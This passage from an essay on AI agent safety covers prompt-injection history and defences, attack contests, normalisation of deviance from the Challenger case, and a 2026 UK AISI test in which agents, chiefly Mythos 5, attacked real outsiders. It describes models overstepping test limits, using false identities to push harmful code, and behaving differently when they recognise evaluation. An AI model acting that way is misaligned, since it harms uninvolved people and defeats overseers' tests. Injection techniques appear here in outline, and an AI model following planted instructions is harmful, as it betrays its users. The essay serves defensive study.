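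### Paid attackers and early defenders

Paid attack competitions represent criminals better than volunteers do, because the organisers let anyone enter and offer prize money for each way of making an agent break its rules. In one large contest in 2025, entrants eventually got every agent to break its rules. Such a contest measures how much effort an attack takes and whether a new safeguard increases that effort. As with hired specialists, though, the organisers choose the targets.

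Early access gives defenders a strong model before others can get it. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI has used frontier models to search its own research platform for faulty settings. This is the adaptation buffer in practice, and it gives a useful measure of how many holes a defender can find and close before an attacker has the same help. But the developer has to choose whom to invite. The schools and small public agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about are unlikely to be invited first, and might lack the staff to use a model if they were.

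### Agents that nobody should build

Some researchers think nobody should build the most autonomous agents, even to test them. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They ranked systems by how much control the user gives up. The lowest level is a model whose output doesn't affect what the program does next, and the highest is an agent that writes and runs new code without human constraint. They considered values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and found that the risks to people grow as systems become more autonomous. They saw no clear benefit of full autonomy that would outweigh those risks, and they favour agents that leave a person some control.

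The argument for banning fully autonomous agents applies even to agents without bad aims, because a system that makes ordinary errors becomes more dangerous as fewer people can catch them. But such a ban is hard to define. Tens of millions of people now use agents that write and run code, usually under a permission system that the user can often loosen with a few clicks. A ban would therefore need to specify which constraints a user may not remove.

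The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that very capable agents may acquire goals their makers never intended, including keeping themselves running, and may deceive people to protect those goals. They propose separating understanding from action by building a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own in the world. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use it for research, or to estimate the risk that another agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that risk was too high.

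Bengio's case for restraint faces two objections. An agent is a model in a loop, so anyone who can ask a good question-answering system which step to take next, and run the answer, is well on the way to building one. And if only a few developers held back, they would leave the market to the rest. Neither objection shows that Bengio is wrong about the danger. His argument is stronger if tests before release are unreliable, and in the summer of 2026 there was new reason to think they might be.

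### The British test of July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To see the most the agents could do, it switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left the agents connected to the internet. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

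In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project unrelated to the test, and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The institute shut everything down within about an hour. It found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, thanks to human vigilance.

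The institute could have foreseen some of this. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. But agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were sound, and the institute had not expected anything so severe.

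Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then studied the episode for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During the incident, the model had written in its reasoning that the people it targeted were simulated. The researchers took its working summary from just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer and the internet were real, and let the model continue while another program imitated the outside world. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it kept attacking even after 16. When the researchers also added an explicit order not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

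This is a problem for tests that consist of questions. A developer that asked Mythos 5 whether it would be wrong to attack a stranger would often have received the right answer, even though the model went on to attack. Six of the seven models in this part of the study showed this gap between answers and actions, though for three of them it largely disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

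Claude Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in the comparison, was the exception and never attacked in these replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model writing more often that it might be under evaluation. A model that holds back because it recognises a test may still attack on a real job. Anthropic's newer models were generally better, but the trend does not extend to every developer. UK AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulation more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The researchers left Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

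In Anthropic's own simulation of a similar incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, which makes the result hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence, because some models state that they are in a simulation even when they are working on real tasks.

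Better tests can help to some degree. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set-up that models could not reliably tell from real use. But in April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox with countermeasures against discovery, and the agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. Testers will probably have to keep rebuilding their tests as models get better at recognising them.

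Connecting a test to the real world is the surest way to make it realistic, but it also lets the agent affect real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber testing. Attempts to seal off a test can also fail. In four other incidents that Anthropic disclosed, a faulty configuration left its models connected to the internet, although their prompts stated that they had no access. In one of those cases, 15 outside systems installed a harmful package that a model had published. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so such leaks seem rare. But it acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

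The British test therefore only partly supports the case for learning before release. It revealed a dangerous tendency without releasing the agent to the public, and two organisations published detailed studies of it within three months. But it did so by exposing strangers to the agent, and unlike the residents of Edge Esmeralda, they had not agreed to take part. The institute now requires its testers to justify any internet access and is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions during a run.

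## The case that small failures make danger seem normal

The UK AI Security Institute was slow to reconsider open internet access. The third camp in the debate over release expects such lapses to happen often, whether after a run of small failures or during a long quiet spell.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the camp's central idea, normalisation of deviance, by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, with popularising the idea.

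### How NASA came to accept burnt seals

The shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and two rubber O-rings, a main seal and a backup, sealed each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Some NASA engineers had doubts early on. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and a 1978 memo warned of gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". NASA kept the design, and the flights went as follows.

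| Flight | Damage to the rings | What NASA did next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A main ring lost 53 thousandths of an inch | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Main rings eroded in two joints | Accepted some erosion as a known risk |
| January 1985 | Gas got past main rings, and heat reached a backup ring | Judged the condition acceptable |
| April 1985 | A main ring lost 171 thousandths and never sealed; its backup also eroded | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

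After the 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 90 thousandths of an inch of a ring. A ring with 95 thousandths missing had still sealed in the laboratory, so the margin was only about 5%. But the engineers now had a limit, and they no longer counted damage within it as a failure. The ring that lost 171 thousandths had failed to seal, a case the calculation did not cover. In response, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed the launch constraint, which required his team to address the problem before every flight, but he waived it each time.

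The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette. The shuttle flew with eroded rings and came back, so people felt they could lower their standards a little "because we got away with it last time".

Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the people involved followed the rules and believed they had done everything possible for safety. The signs of danger were confusing at the time. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Engineers thought some incidents were too odd to recur, while others became so common that they seemed to show the machine was working as predicted. Each decision to fly then became a precedent for the next. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

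She adds two causes outside the engineers' reasoning. First, NASA needed to keep to its schedule to secure its annual funding, so it would stop flights for a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Second, senior officials depended on the booster team for their evidence. In February 1985 the team's 18-page briefing on the rings raised cold weather as a concern, but by the time it reached the top-level review it had been reduced to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

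Ring damage turned out to depend heavily on temperature. Challenger's last launch was at about 31°F (−1°C), and the coldest before it had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers opposed launching, and their managers overruled them. The night before, managers had looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and seen no pattern, but they had left out the undamaged flights. The warning in the near misses was visible only when they were compared with the undamaged ones. Rings were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

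Challenger is a single case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. NASA accepted flaws in many other parts of the shuttle, presumably without losing a crew over most of them. The case is good evidence of how a standard can slip, but not of how often that leads to catastrophe.

### Rehberger and Willison on agents

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that language models do not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker can add text to their input, so a cautious company would treat their output as untrusted. Yet companies, he says, increasingly let that output trigger actions with real consequences. Because this usually goes well, they relax their guard or drop human oversight, and they "confuse the absence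 of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

The comparison with NASA is imperfect, but most of the differences make the position of agents look worse. NASA had a written standard, so investigators could later trace each departure from it. A company that has just given its agent access to the payroll may never have written down what it would refuse to allow. NASA also recovered its boosters from the sea and measured the damage to the rings. An agent that reads a hidden instruction and happens to ignore it may leave no noticeable trace, so its owner could have dozens of near misses and believe there had been none. Agents also face thieves who look for weak targets, whereas the hazard to NASA's joints was cold weather.

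One advantage with agents is that a bad decision is easier to reverse, if someone decides to do so. A software fix can take days, while some of Thiokol's proposed long-term fixes would have taken several years.

Willison had worried for some time that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused large economic harm that made headlines. He was worried more about whether people would act on the problem than whether they would discover it. If he is right, small failures are the worst kind, because they are too minor to force a change but frequent enough for people to get used to them.

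NASA's later history suggests that even a large and public loss may not stop danger from seeming normal. After Challenger, the agency reviewed its whole list of critical parts, recorded anomalies to track them over time, and promised to put safety ahead of schedule. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia to a piece of insulating foam. Foam had been striking shuttles for years, and NASA had come to accept the strikes much as it had accepted the eroded rings. Vaughan, who worked for the Columbia investigation, found that some of the earlier reforms had never been fully carried out. NASA created a new safety office but did not give it the direct authority the commission had called for. Budget cuts then reduced the safety staff, and the growing number of safe flights made the cuts seem reasonable.

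### Why a clean record says little

Suppose a company lets its agent pay invoices without approval, and this causes a disaster once in 1,000 uses on average. The chance that any one use goes well is 0.999. If the uses are independent of one another, the chance that 100 in a row go well is

0.999^100 ≈ 0.905, or about 90%.

A practice with a one in 1,000 risk of failure per use will usually get through 100 uses without trouble, as a perfectly safe practice always would, so a clean record of that length is only weak evidence of safety. A manager who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after seeing that record, raise the probability that the practice is safe from 50% to only about 52%. If the risk were one in 1,000, it would take roughly 3,000 uses for the chance of a clean record to fall to about 5%.

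The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight. If the risk of disaster had been one in 25 on every flight, 24 safe returns in a row would still have happened more than a third of the time. The eroded O-rings were much better evidence of the danger than the safe returns were of safety, but NASA gave them less weight.

The same arithmetic also gives some support to those who favour learning through release. If each of the 35 million weekly users of OpenAI's agents ran the one-in-1,000 practice once a week, there would be about 35,000 disasters a week, yet 99.9% of users would see nothing go wrong in a given week. Live use on that scale can therefore reveal a danger very quickly to anyone who counts all the cases.

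Even a huge clean record is weaker evidence of safety when attackers are involved, because estimating risk from past results assumes that the risk stays fixed. The risk of prompt injection depends on how many criminals are trying it and what they stand to gain, so a year without incidents may only mean that they were attacking other targets.

### Experiments on near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, decision researchers at Georgetown University, have spent years testing how people respond to near misses, which they define as events in which disaster was a real possibility and chance helped to prevent it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers tend to judge such an event as a success and so feel safer, even if the calculated risk has not changed. In one of their experiments, two groups read the same data about failures,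 but only one group also read a paragraph describing near misses, so any difference in their later choices could be attributed to that paragraph.

Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a later pair of experiments on natural disasters by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin. In the first, participants chose how much flood insurance to buy. Those who had experienced a near miss bought less than those who hadn't, and some bought none. In the second, participants decided whether to evacuate before a possible hurricane, and those who had earlier escaped by luck were again less willing to protect themselves.

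The researchers ran both experiments with members of the public and with specialists in risk and natural disasters, and found the same pattern in each group, so security professionals may not be immune either. Participants also had information that the danger was high, so publishing an agent's failure rate may not correct the mistake.

Near misses can make people either less or more cautious. A 2012 paper, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls this a *resilient* near miss, because people take it as proof that the system can cope. When people instead see a disaster that almost happened, which she calls a *vulnerable* near miss, they are more likely to take precautions. The same facts may lead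 to either response, depending on whether the account draws attention to the harm that nearly followed.

If an agent tries to email a customer list to a stranger and the message bounces because of a typo in the address, a manager could truthfully be told either that no data left the company or that only a typo kept the list from reaching the stranger. Dillon's evidence suggests that the second description is more likely to make the manager restrict the agent's access to email.

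Choices in these experiments were mostly hypothetical, and behaviour outside the laboratory is less consistent. Dillon herself cites a study of Hurricane Bertha, which threatened South Carolina in 1996 but struck North Carolina instead. The study found that this false alarm played only a minor part in whether South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, found that near-losses changed the supply of and demand for insurance when people were unsure what others would do, but did not change how individuals valued it on their own. That could matter for companies choosing how much freedom to give their agents, since they also watch their competitors.

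### When close calls make people stricter

The best reply to the third camp is that some industries have learned from near misses, with American airlines the strongest example. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, examined records from 1990 to 2007, controlling for lasting differences between airlines. They found that airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. The risk of death had by then fallen to 0.003 per 100 million passengers, which would be unlikely if every close call made airlines more careless.

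But the airlines did not improve after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Peter Madsen found that airlines learned from a near miss only if it fit a category people already recognised and they knew that events in that category had caused accidents before. Similarly, NASA was willing to stop flying for a cracked fuel duct but not for a scorched seal. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen said that airlines still paid more attention to near misses than any other industry, so other industries presumably overlook even more of them.

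In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines jet ran off the end of a short runway at Burbank, California, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk", which had worked before. Madsen and his colleagues treat the accident as a clear example of normalisation of deviance in an industry with an excellent safety record.

Near-miss counts are also hard to interpret. In one month of surveillance at four American airports, aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in Atlanta and 5 times in Memphis. But Atlanta had far more traffic, so its rate was about 8 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, compared with about 30 in Memphis. A high rate could mean that an airport is dangerous, or that its staff are skilled at handling aircraft close together. Someone has to investigate the individual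 cases to find out which.

Aviation has rules that make it easier for staff to report errors, and methods that help investigators interpret brief lapses, according to an LSE review of Macrae's book *Close Calls*. Vaughan's account of NASA suggests that the people who judge a risk also need funding and evidence that don't come from the people who want to proceed. After the Columbia shuttle disaster, investigators recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

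Agents only partly meet these conditions. Prompt injection meets one of Madsen's conditions because it is a recognised category. It did not meet the other if Willison was right in late 2025 that it had not yet caused a loss big enough to make headlines. The company that investigates an agent's failure is also often the one that sells the agent.

### Did the standard tighten or loosen?

The airline record shows that normalisation is avoidable, and NASA's shows that it can return after people think they have dealt with it. Neither shows which is happening with agents. The question in security, permissions, users' trust, liability and incident reporting is whether the working standard tightened or loosened after a failure or a quiet period.

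The working standard is what people let an agent do and how bad a failure has to be before they stop it. This may differ from the official policy. NASA's launch constraint was a stricter rule on paper, but the shuttle kept flying. Similarly, a user worn down by constant approval requests may approve the hundredth without reading it, which loosens the working standard even though no setting has changed.

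A company can be right to loosen a standard when it has learned something, such as that a new safeguard has cut its agent's measured rate of failures. But if it gives the agent more freedom only because nothing has gone wrong yet, it is repeating NASA's reasoning about the space shuttle's O-rings.

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both tightened their controls after the agent failures they disclosed in 2026. It is also too early to tell whether those changes will last, because neither organization has yet been through a quiet period as long as the one in which NASA's reforms wore away.

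## Prompt injection and the growth of security norms

Prompt injection has one of the longest written records of any security problem facing AI agents, which makes it easier to separate what people learned through live deployment from what researchers already knew. Willison named it in September 2022, more than two years before agents became common products. In the summer of 2026, developers were still working out their rules for handling it.

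### One channel for instructions and data

A language model receives the user's request and strangers' words in the same stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably shows the model whose instructions to follow. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that following instructions in text is also what makes these models useful. Developers therefore can't simply train models to stop doing it.

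Prompt injection came to notice when Riley Goodside, experimenting with GPT-3, asked it to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to do something else, and the model followed that instruction. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text separately so that the database treats it only as data.

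Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs, but instructions planted in the data still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023, he thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the current design of language models.

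The first public embarrassment came the same week. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. The bot could only write posts, so it did little damage.

### The warnings of 2023

In these early cases, the attacker typed directly to the model. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in text that somebody else's model would later read, which they called indirect prompt injection. The attack worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and applications they had built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read instructions that a person viewing the same web page would not see.

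Much of their list of threats would describe agent security in 2026. They described an email assistant that reads an attacker's message, looks up personal data and sends it out. They also foresaw instructions that spread from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm, and others that stay in a model's memory after the conversation ends. The attack required little technical skill, which they thought would give criminals an economic reason to try it. They expected the danger to grow as systems became more autonomous, and wrote that effective defences were lacking.

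People had described prompt injection, and the email case in particular, before agents were common. This history partly supports the case for learning through release, because Goodside needed access to GPT-3 and Greshake and colleagues needed access to Bing Chat. But their work did not require anybody to trust those systems with real mail or money, and a restricted preview for researchers could have given them much the same opportunity.

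### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Over the next two years, the same kind of flaw turned up in one product after another. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, starting with ChatGPT and ending with OpenAI's browser agent Operator. The list also includes products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Slack and Anthropic. The companies fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which stolen data could leave, but the fixes did not stop the model from following planted instructions.

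In June 2025, Willison turned this pattern into a rule of thumb. He described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to fetch the user's secrets and send them out, but the theft fails if any of the three is missing.

Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) made this a design rule for developers. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

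- it can process untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person must approve what the agent does, or its actions must pass some other reliable check. The last property is broader than Willison's because it covers paying a bill or deleting a file as well as sending out data.

The agent that books a hotel in Lyon has all three properties. Meta discusses a very similar travel assistant. It would let the assistant read the open web and use the traveller's private details, but require it to ask her before making any reservation or payment. Meta would also stop the assistant from visiting web addresses it had composed itself, since such an address can carry stolen information. The traveller would still get her hotel, but she could no longer leave the whole job to the assistant.

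### An email assistant with one part removed

Meta's main example is an assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail for context and sends replies. A spam message with hidden instructions could make the assistant gather private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the three conditions, but each choice has a different drawback for the user.

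| Condition removed | How the developer removes it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The assistant reads mail only from approved senders | Help with first messages from new customers, landlords or hotels |
| Private data | The assistant works without the existing inbox | Replies that draw on earlier messages, which is much of the point |
| Sending out | The assistant writes only to approved recipients, or a person checks each draft | Replies to strangers while the user is busy or asleep |

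The approved-senders version fails if a criminal takes over a friend's account, because the criminal is then an approved sender. For most people the last version is probably the best trade-off, because the assistant can still sort, summarise and draft. Willison also considers the outgoing route generally the easiest to cut. But if the protection is a person checking drafts, it works only if that person reads them. Meta warns that a user who blindly confirms a warning can defeat a design that follows the rule.

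An attacker can also do harm without stealing any data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a test in which a marketing email led an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Read strictly, Meta's rule would require approval before the assistant marked anything as read, but it would not prevent a misleading summary. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover such lesser harms.

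Preventing data from getting out is also harder than it sounds. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail without approval only to the user's own inbox, but Willison (2026) describes how data could still leak because those messages could contain images that contacted an outside website when the user opened them. In July 2026, Ayush Paul found that Claude could reveal a user's name, city and employer through its choice of links on a hostile website. Anthropic fixed the flaw and said it had already identified the problem internally.

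Both of these were modest discoveries. People already knew that an agent could leak data, and outsiders found which route was open in a particular product. Live products attract many people who look for such routes, but a hired tester with the same product could have found these two.

OpenAI applied the principle to ChatGPT in June 2026 with a setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said the setting took away some functionality and was meant for people at higher risk. Willison welcomed it, but inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings did not robustly protect users' data from a determined attacker.

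### What paid attackers found

Two large public contests measured how often such attacks work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest that spring in which entrants attacked agents equipped with simulated tools. Dziemian and colleagues ran a second, three-week contest. Both offered prizes and had the support of the UK AI Security Institute and leading developers.

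| | Contest published July 2025 | Contest published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate | 27.1% of sessions for indirect attacks, 5.7% for direct ones | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

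The lower rates in the later contest do not show that agents had become safer. The organisers of the earlier contest divided successful attacks by the number of user sessions, while Dziemian and colleagues divided them by the number of individual attempts. The later contest also set attackers a harder task, because an attack generally counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it.

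Within the first contest, however, entrants who planted instructions in data succeeded nearly five times as often as those who tried to persuade the agent directly. An agent that reads text from strangers is therefore a much easier target than a chatbot facing a hostile user, as Greshake and colleagues had feared.

Neither contest gives much reason to expect more capable models to solve the problem. The organisers of the first found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and Dziemian and colleagues found a weak one that could easily have been chance. How each developer trained its models seemed to matter more. Claude Opus 4.5 did best: 0.5% of attacks on it succeeded, with at least one success in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5% of attacks succeeding and at least one success in all 37. Successful attacks accumulated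 at a fairly steady rate against every model, so the attackers were not running out of ideas.

Different developers' models also shared weaknesses. One family of attacks worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also succeeded on the other models. A company that uses two developers' agents to check each other has less protection than it might suppose, because the agents, like the backup systems Short described, do not fail independently.

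Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Their entrants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a thief writing to a stranger's assistant knows neither. But a thief can send the same message to a million assistants. If the real success rate were 0.05%, a tenth of the best model's contest rate, the attack would succeed against about 500 of them. This is why Willison calls a product that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security.

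### Twelve defences and one exception

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output from a model). Some defences added warnings to the model's instructions, and others trained the model on known attacks. Others used a separate filter to screen text, or a hidden check to reveal whether planted text had taken control. Most of the defences' original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

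Those evaluations had mainly used fixed collections of old attacks, or general methods that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, mostly with programs that tried a text and then revised it based on the result. These attacks got past most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. One model trained to resist prompt injection let through 96% of the adapted attacks, compared with 2% of the attacks in its original test.

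The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human entrants. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. But individual attempts often failed. Against a defence called MELON, the success rate ranged from zero to 2.4% depending on the model, and for one version of Gemini it was 0.4% with the defence and 11.1% without. These comparisons are noisy because entrants put more effort into some challenges than others, and several defended agents did worse than undefended ones. The results suggest that some defences make an attacker work harder, but that none of the 12 can justify giving an agent powers that would be disastrous if an attacker gained control of it.

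Nasr and colleagues exposed the weaknesses of these defences using simulated mailboxes and paid volunteers, and no customer lost anything. This is some of the best evidence that society can learn about agents before release. If developers had put the defences into products and waited, a year without incidents might have made them look sound.

They left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attacks were bound to fail against these in most of the selected scenarios, because planted text arrives too late to change the plan. The best known of these designs is CaMeL, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as turning the user's request into a small program and tracking where every piece of data came from. This design comes closer than the other defences to the separation that solved SQL injection.

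For the trip to Lyon, the program might find the conference dates, search for hotels under 150 euros, book one and write to the organiser. A dishonest review might still affect which hotel the agent picks, but it could not add a step that forwards the woman's mail. The restriction also makes the agent less flexible. If she asks it to read the organiser's message and do whatever it requires, a stranger's text has to shape the plan, which the design does not allow. Nasr and colleagues note that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks, and the tasks they exclude are often the unpredictable ones people want agents for.

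### From research to industry guidance

By June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had accepted most of this. Its brief, which was not binding, advised against relying on detection alone and recommended fixed limits on an agent's tools and permitted actions, placed outside the model's reasoning so that planted text cannot override them. It used the lethal trifecta to explain the risk and suggested removing one of the three conditions as a possible measure for higher-risk uses. It also told companies to weigh the loss of usefulness.

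Guidance for customers followed in August 2026, when OpenAI published *Agent security in the enterprise*. It told companies that a valid login might let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent may take there. An ordinary employee's login works partly because the employee will usually ignore a stranger's email asking for the payroll, and a company can't assume that an agent will do the same.

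Developers have also begun to publish how often attacks succeed when they launch or change a product. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in most Claude Code plans. This mode screens the coding agent's actions. Anthropic also published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its three latest models in auto mode. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen.

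No successes in 720 attempts is a much better result than any in the contests, but it does not mean zero risk. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of about 0.4% would still produce no successes in roughly one in 20 such tests. Attempts within the same scenario are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. A criminal could also study auto mode for weeks and design an attack around it, which is how Nasr and colleagues defeated defences with similarly impressive scores. Willison asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. He had predicted that coding agents would cause a disaster like Challenger in 2026, though he said he very much hoped to be wrong.

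Even so, a published rate is better than a general assurance of safety, because outsiders can challenge it. It is most useful when the developer also says who attacked, how many times they tried and whether they could adapt to what they saw.

### What attackers were doing on the web

Contests show what skilled people can do for prize money. In April 2026, Google published a search for prompt injections that people had actually placed on web pages. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages. They first looked for typical phrases, then used Gemini to judge whether the suspicious text belonged on its page, and finally checked the results by hand. The later steps filtered out articles about prompt injection, which would otherwise have made up most of the results.

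Much of what remained was not criminal. Some website owners had planted instructions that changed an assistant's tone as a joke, and some had added guidance to help it summarise the page accurately. Businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Others wanted to keep agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and several contained instructions to delete users' files. These attempts were mostly crude, and many looked like experiments or pranks. Google did not find significant numbers of attacks using the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

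The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute figures, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases will miss attacks that are worded differently. A search of public web pages also can't find attacks sent by email, the most important route for an email assistant. The scan is good evidence that most attackers on the open web were still amateurs, but much weaker evidence about the total danger.

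Other reports had similar findings, with some signs that attackers were organised. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and suspected that the attackers were sharing tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

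Researchers were still well ahead of criminals. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that July, with Claude for Chrome among the targets. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a test at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies and lifted spending caps. If criminals were mostly still using crude methods while the researchers' attacks worked, their inexperience, and not just good defences, helps explain the quiet on the open web.

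Google's explanation for the delay is that attacks were less worth the effort because earlier AI systems often failed to carry out a malicious action reliably, even after an attacker had gained control of them. More capable agents are better targets, and attackers can use their own agents to reduce the work, so Google expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

### Counting the losses

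Losses from prompt injection are harder to count than attempts. In one well-known live case, the logistics firm DPD switched off a customer-service bot that customers had taught to swear. In September 2025, The Economist described the incident as annoying but not costly, and Willison told the magazine that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection.

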